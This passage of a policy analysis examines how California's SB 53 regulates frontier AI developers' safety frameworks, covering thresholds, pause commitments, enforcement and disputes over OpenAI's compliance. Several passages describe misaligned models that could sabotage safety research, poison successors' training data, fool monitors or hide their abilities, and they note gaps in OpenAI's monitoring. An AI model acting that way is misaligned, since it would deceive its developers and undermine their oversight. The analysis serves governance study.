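A company can also change whether a model counts as dangerous by changing the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. This sequence does not prove that the test results led xAI to remove the thresholds, but a reader who had relied on the draft would have expected Grok 4 to count as dangerous.

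Developers also choose the burden of proof for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, which is much easier to establish than that the model has reached it. Anthropic similarly applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Both companies chose to be cautious when in doubt, but another developer's framework could treat every model as safe until a test proves otherwise. SB 53 would allow that approach to assessing thresholds.

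### What a transparency report must show

According to the text reproduced by AGORA, a large frontier developer's transparency report has to summarise only the catastrophic risk assessments carried out "pursuant to" the developer's framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework only to a set of written questions, but also runs a trial in which volunteers using the model do alarmingly well at a laboratory task. The report must cover the questions but probably need not mention the trial.

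Two things limit this freedom. First, a company that did not mention the trial but announced that testing had found no cause for concern would risk breaking the ban on materially misleading statements. Saying nothing about the results would be legally safer. Second, a broadly worded framework can bring more tests within the reporting duty. xAI, for example, lists question sets, adversarial testing, studies of human uplift and simulations among the evaluations it may use, so it would struggle to argue that a trial with volunteers fell outside its framework. The law therefore gives a company that wants to report little a reason to promise only a short, precise list of tests.

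The report must state results, but a brief summary is enough. The statute doesn't require developers to disclose the questions, the number of attempts, the tools the model had, the score that would have counted as a failure, or the scores of human experts. Developers must describe and justify any redaction of trade secrets or security details, but a company that leaves those details out by writing a short summary has made no redaction to justify.

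Some companies promise more. Meta says it will describe its elicitation methods, the time and resources it spent, outside evaluators' access, and human expert scores where it has them. A reader with that information could spot most of the tricks in the table above.

The duty still improves on voluntary commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A large frontier developer that did this today with a new frontier model, and published the information nowhere else, would break the law.

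### Outside scores for the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at SaferAI, have made the fullest attempt to grade these documents. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups and another did it for governance, then two more checked all the scores. Each framework received between 0% (no mention) and 100% on each criterion, and a phrase like "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

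Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%. Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Every company scored below 25% on setting a tolerance for risk (the greatest probability and severity of harm that it will accept). Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. SB 53 likewise doesn't specify how a number of casualties translates into a level of capability.

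The researchers chose a deliberately demanding standard, drawn from industries with decades of experience, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean it does a third of what it should. They scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, so a company could do well by defining a clear threshold that was far too high. They assessed only the frameworks, so a company with strong practices and little paperwork would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

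The scores are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the versions that the study covered. The researchers chose Anthropic's voluntary policy over its SB 53 document because the policy was more comprehensive, so Anthropic's score is weak evidence of what California can enforce.

Rankings change with the method. AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5% because it looked beyond the frameworks to areas such as research and model cards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also used broader criteria, including military contracts, and gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. xAI does badly on both the narrow and the broad measures, so its low score is less likely to be the result of one particular method.

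### The case for leaving tests to developers

Tests go out of date quickly. In December 2025, xAI cited independent assessments that put its models below a human professional at offensive hacking, and it relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent misuse. Six months later, xAI wrote that frontier models working as agents could already give attackers meaningful help. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. Testing methods are also unsettled. As recently as July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) proposed a new approach to one of the basic questions. If California had written a list of benchmarks into SB 53 in 2025, some would probably be useless by now, and companies would still have to run them.

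The companies also have the unreleased models and most of the expertise. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later rules will need.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) replies that transparency alone is not enough. The advocacy group points out that several companies warned in 2025 that their models might help people make biological weapons, and that several found their models being used for cyberattacks. These warnings and discoveries are good evidence that the danger is real, but they don't show that a legislature could have written a better test.

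The scores from Stelling and colleagues help separate what companies cannot yet do from what they have chosen not to do. On analysing and evaluating risk, the group that includes thresholds, a company that copied all the best practice would still score only 39%. That supports the companies' claim that nobody has solved the problem. On governance, the same company would score 75%, while the median is 20%. Immature methods cannot explain that gap, because appointing a risk officer or bringing in internal auditors requires no new science.

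Anthropic's own policy also weakens the argument that developers should choose thresholds and tests because they know their models best. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

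There is therefore a strong case for letting developers choose their tests, but a much weaker one for leaving the rest of the testing process to them. A law could let developers choose the questions but require them to publish, before testing begins, how hard they will try to bring out the model's abilities and what result would count as a failure. This rule would not go out of date when a benchmark did. It would also require little paperwork, since xAI published a pass mark for biology and chemistry in one sentence.

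## Mitigations and deployment without a duty to halt

Once a developer concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer's own framework governs the response. SB 53 requires the developer only to describe how it bases mitigations on its assessments and how it reviews the adequacy of both "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively internally. The statute does not require any particular mitigation or set a level of remaining risk above which a developer must hold a model back.

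"Adequacy" is the nearest thing to a safety standard in these clauses, but the statute neither defines it nor attaches any consequence to a bad result. A developer that reviews its safeguards, finds them inadequate and releases the model anyway has still carried out a review. It breaks SB 53 only if its framework rules the release out. (SB 1047 would have banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm.)

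Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems. Under SB 53, a company could publish such a finding and release the model the same day.

SB 53 gives the state no chance to object before a model is deployed. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with," deployment, and no official has to read or approve it. The Attorney General can sue afterwards, but the chapter on frameworks contains no procedure for stopping a release, and the only injunctions SB 53 mentions are for whistleblowers.

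### From a Monday test to a Friday release

Suppose that a large frontier developer tests a new model on Monday and finds that it has crossed the company's highest threshold for cyberattack. The company wants to sell access to the model on Friday. What SB 53 requires in between depends on which of three frameworks the company has written:

- The *halt* framework stops development and deployment until certain safeguards work.
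- The *review* framework promises only that a committee will look at the evidence before the chief executive decides.
- The *rival* framework promises the same halt, but lifts it if a competitor has already released a similar model.

| Day | Halt | Review | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the model crosses the threshold | Stop development | Send the results to the committee | Stop development, unless a similar model is already on the market |
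| Tuesday: engineers work on the safeguards | Keep everything else stopped | Take any steps that the framework attaches to the results | Make any checks of the competitor's model that the framework promises |
| Wednesday: managers want staff to use the model for most of their coding | Refuse, if the halt covers internal use | Let the committee look at the evidence first | Agree, if the exception covers internal use |
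| Thursday: the chief executive decides on release | Release only if the safeguards work | Hear the committee, then decide either way | Release if the exception applies |
| Friday: the model goes on sale | Publish the transparency report; a release without the safeguards breaks the framework | Publish the transparency report | Publish the transparency report |

Everything in the table before Friday comes from the company's own promises. Crossing a threshold is not a critical safety incident, so the company has nothing to report to OES on Monday. If it assesses the risk of Wednesday's internal use, it can hold the summary until the next date on its reporting schedule, which may be almost three months away. The ban on misleading statements applies all week, but it does not require the company to announce anything. The company has to summarise the results of its assessments in the transparency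 report, so the public would learn that the model had crossed the threshold when the model went on sale.

A company with the halt framework might try to remove the halt on Thursday. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so customers could use the model for four weeks before anyone outside the company read the revised framework. It is uncertain whether the change would protect the company in court, since the framework on its website would still include the halt on the day of release.

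The rival framework is stricter than the review framework only while every competitor is either careful or behind in capability. If several companies adopt the same exception, one careless release can allow all of them to use it, and each can then cite the others as justification.

### Use inside the company

The decision to use a model internally could matter more than the decision to deploy it. A company can use a model internally for months without "deploying" it as SB 53 defines the term, and it has strong reasons to do so. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statements that staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development and that their productivity rose fourfold on average.

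The same paper describes how a misaligned or compromised model that does AI research could manipulate safety studies, insert flaws into code or poison the data used to train its successors. This could happen even if nobody outside the company has access to the model.

SB 53 lets developers decide what must happen before they use a model extensively internally. As Charnock and colleagues point out, it also does not specify what information developers should disclose about internal deployments. The information they list includes how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested the model's ability to fool its monitors. A developer could leave all of this out of its confidential summaries to OES.

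Some companies promise more than SB 53 requires. Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches its High threshold for hacking.

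But such safeguards can have gaps in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that the company's monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. The company has since extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. SB 53 lets each developer decide whether to devote that much computing power to a safeguard that no customer sees.

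### How promises to pause have changed

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the substance of this commitment. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable.

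On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that promise with narrower ones that depend on competitors. Under the current version, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
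- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if one serious competitor is careless. Both are also narrower than they seem, because "highly capable" refers only to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only the higher threshold for biological weapons would not trigger a promise of delay. For such a model, Anthropic promises to apply safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses.

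The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. But if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the same risk, the policy requires both the board and the trust that helps govern the company to approve the risk report.

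Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might also be impossible for one company to build, and it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have kept its old structure by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

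The other reason was competition. The policy argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

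People had understood the old promise differently. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Another replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy that way more than a dozen times. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the wording of the policy's earlier versions.

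OpenAI still promises to halt development in some cases, but the promise is weaker than it was. The 2025 Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical threshold until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, development can resume once OpenAI has written down what the safeguards must be, although another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 casualties or $1 billion in SB 53. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

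The same revision added an exception that depends on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the exception much narrower than the one in the Monday-to-Friday example, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

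In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. The policy texts support this for Anthropic, which dropped its general commitment. For OpenAI, they support "weakened" but not "voided".

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put further deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols, if a model reached an early-warning threshold before the mitigations were ready. In version 2, from February 2025, it said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, reasoning that some mitigations do society much less good if only one developer uses them. The institute recommends that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding", and adds that it is still unclear which body inside the company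 could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

The finding is least certain for Meta. The institute's main recommendations for the company cover whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits, but not pausing. The institute also campaigns for stronger AI regulation, so its emphasis is not neutral, though seven outside experts did the grading.

The companies are right that a pause by one of them may achieve little, but this is a reason to have a rule that binds them all. SB 53 covers every large frontier developer and could have included such a rule. Instead, it lets each company decide whether to stop and whether to make stopping depend on the others. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. All of them would want companies in several countries,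 including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. None has defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would prevent developers from "quietly" abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it retreated from the pause in its own voluntary policy, but did so openly, publishing the new policy with a long explanation. If the pause had been in its statutory framework, SB 53 would have required little more, since Anthropic would only have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

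### OpenAI's Astra at the Critical threshold

A real case like the Monday-to-Friday example occurred over about four weeks with OpenAI's Astra model. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, it paused the internal activities involving the model that did not yet meet its stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

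OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks because other models had intruded into Hugging Face. On 18 August it reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, was still on hold while smaller runs went ahead. It restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

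The finding that should have triggered a halt therefore came in the same announcement as the conclusion that Astra was safe enough to release. This does not show that OpenAI broke its policy. It had tightened its controls before it was sure of the result, as a cautious company should, and it reported great cost and delay to its research. But the episode shows how much discretion a company keeps under a commitment to halt if it decides both when the halt begins and what ends it.

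OpenAI also had to judge whether Astra's safeguards were enough for a model that can break into well-protected systems, and SB 53 sets no figure for checking that judgement. In tests of attempts to get round its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards backed up the refusals, including automatic filters and limits on who could use the most advanced abilities.

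Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. The new policy may well be better, but the rewrite comes just as the old one has begun to restrict a product.

### Who held models back in 2026

Two other decisions in 2026 kept powerful models away from most users, and neither relied on SB 53. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance,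 in some cases for less than $50 a run.

Anthropic's voluntary policy contains no threshold for hacking, so it did not require Anthropic to limit the release. The company's separate SB 53 framework does cover cyberattacks, but the statute would have allowed a general release unless that framework ruled one out. The limited release probably counted as deployment under SB 53, because the partners used the model to protect their systems rather than mainly to evaluate it. If so, Anthropic had to publish the same transparency report as it would have for a general release.

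In June, the restraint came from the federal government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

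The department cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's safeguards did not protect Fable 5 from the order, and California had no part in the decision.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in November 2025 that SB 53 would make a poor federal standard, partly because it lacks emergency powers. The group wanted federal experts to have legal authority to respond when a catastrophe is imminent. The Commerce Department later acted quickly without such a law, but its order relied on a power that Congress had designed for controlling exports. A developer could not have learned from SB 53, or from its own framework, how to avoid such an order.

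### The European rule on acceptable risk

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) comes closer to a duty to halt. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

Its safety chapter asks signatories to set criteria in advance for when a model's systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms to the public) are acceptable. They may "only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if it meets those criteria. Otherwise they must first reduce the risk, if necessary by withholding, restricting or recalling the model. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, drew on the chapter for a sample framework in which the analysis comes first, followed by a decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

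In the Monday-to-Friday example, a signatory that found the risk unacceptable in its Thursday review could not release the model on Friday without changing something first. A company subject only to California's law could release it without changing anything, if its framework promised only a review.

Signatories write their own criteria, which narrows the difference. A company could still accept a great deal of risk, though it would have to justify its criteria to European regulators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined in July 2025, so it can show compliance with the Act in another way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce the underlying duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

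## How far a developer's own framework binds it

California can also fine a large developer for failing to take safety precautions that it chose itself. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. This is the only part of SB 53 that turns a developer's choice into an obligation. For example, a company doesn't have to promise a month of outside testing, but the state can fine it if it puts that promise in its framework and then skips the tests.

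How far a framework binds its developer depends on its wording. In the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for the California law, OpenAI says that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, so it complies whether or not it consults any. It also says that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough mitigations. This commitment is firm, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so the state would have to show that the company released a model against its own judgement, or without forming one. The promise to publish material changes within 30 days is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can check the dates.

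Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The clause does not cover a smaller firm that voluntarily publishes a framework and then ignores it. A company whose revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2026 is not bound until January 2027.

The Attorney General also has to find out about a breach, and SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out. The state therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

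### Whether a court could order compliance

SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for injunctions. If no other law applied, a company could choose to pay the penalty and keep using a model without the safeguards it had promised.

California's Unfair Competition Law may fill this gap. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and courts generally treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. A judge can then order the company to stop. SB 53 seems to allow this, since its closing provisions add its duties to those in other laws and preserve existing remedies. The Unfair Competition Law might also cover smaller frontier developers, whose duties to report incidents and tell the truth carry no penalty under SB 53.

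It is less clear who could bring such a case. The Unfair Competition Law also lets district attorneys sue. A developer would object that SB 53 lets "only" the Attorney General enforce it, but that word applies to the civil penalty, not to every lawsuit about a violation. California's Supreme Court has also read the Unfair Competition Law broadly. In 2013 it let Bank of America customers base a claim on a federal banking statute even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that statute. A suit by the Attorney General therefore looks fairly safe, and one by a district attorney more doubtful.

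California Attorney General Bonta has already used this route against OpenAI, though for a different purpose. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion, cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute in its caption.

A company under an injunction to follow its framework could amend the framework the next week and ask the judge to lift the order, because the practice it barred would no longer be unlawful. To hold the company to the old framework, the state would need another ground, such as showing that the practice was unfair in itself.

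### Relaxing a promise before a release

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework every year and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Subject to those requirements, the developer can strengthen or weaken the framework as it chooses, without seeking approval or giving advance notice.

Suppose a company's framework promises a month of testing by two outside laboratories before every release. The laboratories fall behind, and on 20 May the managers drop the promise. On 1 June the company releases its new model without any outside testing. On 19 June, the last day SB 53 allows, it posts the revised framework and explains that outside testing had become a bottleneck.

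Anything the company did wrong before 20 May is still a violation. If the old framework required it to give the laboratories access by 1 May and it did not, the later change does not excuse the failure.

The release is harder to judge. The company would argue that the 30-day rule assumes a change can take effect before publication, so the new text governed on 1 June. The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 requires the company to write, comply with and publish a single document, and that a text nobody outside the company has seen is not yet that document. On this view, the company has 30 days to do the paperwork but may not break a promise that is still on its website. The Attorney General's reading fits the act's purpose better, and legislators told courts to construe the act liberally, but no court has ruled on this.

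The company's transparency report on 1 June must state how far outside evaluators were involved, and none were. If the company told customers that day that it follows its published framework, it would probably break the ban on misleading statements.

After 19 June, the old promise no longer applies, and the developer can leave its next model untested too. SB 53 requires a justification but sets no standard for a good one, so citing a "bottleneck" is enough as long as it is true.

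A company with better advice would avoid most of this trouble by posting the new framework on 31 May, because one day's notice would leave the Attorney General with almost nothing to enforce.

Developers could make their promises harder to withdraw by stating in their frameworks that any change that weakens the framework takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, and that the same delay applies to changes to this rule. Because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, the public would then get two months' warning. OpenAI promises much less, committing only to present material updates to a board committee for oversight and to publish them within the 30 days that the law already allows.

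### What a violation costs

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that can owe it, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not explain. For example, a company might promise three safeguards before it uses a model widely internally, but then install none, use the model for 60 days and twice announce that it is following its framework.

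| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The failure to comply, taken as a whole | 1 | $1 million |
| Each broken promise | 3 | $3 million |
| Each broken promise and each false statement | 5 | $5 million |
| Each day without the safeguards | 60 | $60 million |
| Each broken promise on each day | 180 | $180 million |

The third row seems the most natural reading. SB 53 lists false statements separately from failures to comply, so the two announcements should count as separate violations. Counting each day as a violation is harder to defend, because legislators who want daily penalties usually say so, as California's did for water pollution. SB 53 also ties the amount to severity, so a judge can take the 60 days into account without multiplying the penalty by 60. Even the penalty in the last row would be only 0.9% of the $20 billion company's revenue.

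California's Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and a related advertising statute. The total was so large because the trial judge had counted each misleading communication about pelvic mesh as a separate violation. A developer that repeated a false safety claim to enough customers might therefore face larger penalties under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53.

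Safeguards can easily cost more than $1 million. OpenAI said its stricter security had taken "substantial engineering work" and needed "meaningful compute" (Fortune, 2026). A company that cared only about the fine would often save money by breaking a promise to maintain such safeguards, and would save more by removing the promise from its framework first.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The main compliance dispute of 2026 began five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), OpenAI treated the model as its first at the High threshold for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had met the company's bar on all three of its hacking tests.

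OpenAI's Preparedness Framework attaches several safeguards to that threshold, including protection against misalignment, to a High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment". This protection should catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI broke state law by releasing the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and it was "confident" that it had complied.

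Both sides were arguing about one row of a table. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. The neighbouring column describes two risks. The first is that attackers use the model to scale up their operations, and the second is that the model gets around OpenAI's own controls. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" belong to the second risk.

The Midas Project's reading fits the literal text better. OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose, since protection against a misaligned model mainly addresses the second risk and does little about outside attackers, but it requires applying a condition from one column to another. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the language was not ambiguous. So did Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode,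 an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53.

Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI's framework also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" if a model has High capabilities in any tracked category. If this covers every High model, GPT-5.3-Codex needed the report regardless of its autonomy, but if it covers only autonomous models, it suggests that autonomy was the trigger.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know that the model was not autonomous enough, and its evidence was thin. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and expert judgement. It also reported that a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours. That falls short of OpenAI's definition, which requires a model to be able to carry out something like a whole cyberattack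 without human direction, but it does little to show that the model could not do so. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

There was less disagreement about the safeguards themselves. OpenAI had been monitoring employees' use of such models for five months, but it checked their activity only afterwards. It conceded that this monitoring was not good enough at preventing harm, or at stopping a model from subverting other safeguards, to satisfy a formal report on internal deployment. OpenAI therefore probably lacked the safeguards that the framework may have required. If the framework did require them, OpenAI would have breached it by using the model internally on a large scale, because the framework does not tie this particular safeguard to public release.

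The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 made binding. It was the obvious choice because OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until 28 May. In the replies Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed the text's meaning but did not deny that it was binding.

The company might have lost in court even if its misreading was sincere. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. Good faith would affect the severity of the violation, and therefore the size of the penalty.

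OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting one line of its framework before it deployed the model widely. Instead, it explained in the system card what it had meant and promised to clarify the wording in future versions. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a company may change its plan as needed, as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it.

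No court or regulator has publicly ruled on the allegation, and the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

### A second allegation, and no penalty so far

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three further violations, this time of the Frontier Governance Framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework sets out risk tiers from one to three, but that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and again said it was confident in its compliance.

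For hacking, the missing tiers are close to a technicality, because OpenAI had publicly rated Astra as Critical and defines Critical in almost the same words as tier 3. The promise is also weaker than the allegation suggests, because OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".

The allegation is stronger for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework covers only in part. OpenAI states in the legal framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. If it did so for Astra, SB 53 required OpenAI to summarize the assessment and its results in the transparency report. If it did not, it failed to do what the legal framework describes. OpenAI could reply that it covered part of the risk by assessing whether its models can improve themselves, and that it had labelled most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

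As of early December 2026, Attorney General Bonta does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 from any company. The November suit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties, but its caption cites the other two laws. Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

### Whether the duty rewards vague promises

OpenAI got into trouble in February because it had promised something specific. The Midas Project would have found it harder to challenge a company that had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. This suggests a general argument against SB 53's design. Developers can choose what to promise in their frameworks, but those promises are enforceable, so a rational developer will promise less or use vaguer terms.

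Enforcement has been weak so far, with no known penalty in eleven months and a maximum fine that a large company would barely notice. A fine that small won't make a company keep its promises, but it also won't deter the company from making them, which weakens the argument that the law discourages firm commitments. However, a broken promise can also bring bad publicity, subpoenas and trouble in other lawsuits. In its complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company failed to comply with its own internal policies. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to prefer softer wording even if SB 53 had no penalty clause.

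California largely lets developers decide what to promise, but other governments may demand more. OpenAI wrote its legal framework for the EU's code of practice as well, and a company that uses one document for both cannot promise as little as California alone would allow. It can still make different promises for each regime. OpenAI promises to draw up and carry out a plan to correct any failure it finds to follow the EU code, but makes no such promise for California.

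The usual reply to the argument that a rational developer will promise less is that a weak policy hurts its reputation. Customers, employees and researchers compare these policies, and a firm whose policy is obviously weaker risks looking careless. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), for example, compared those of twelve companies. But this pressure has limits. Twenty companies had signed the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing such a policy, so at least eight of them had not done so by December 2025.

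A company can also earn its reputation with a voluntary policy and accept legal duties in a separate framework. Anthropic's score from Stelling and colleagues, for example, rests on its voluntary policy. The truthfulness rule limits this strategy because it covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it appears. But while the state only has to show that a company broke a promise in its framework, for a promise in a voluntary policy it has to show that the company misled people. A company that sincerely made a promise and later dropped it in public probably did not mislead anyone.

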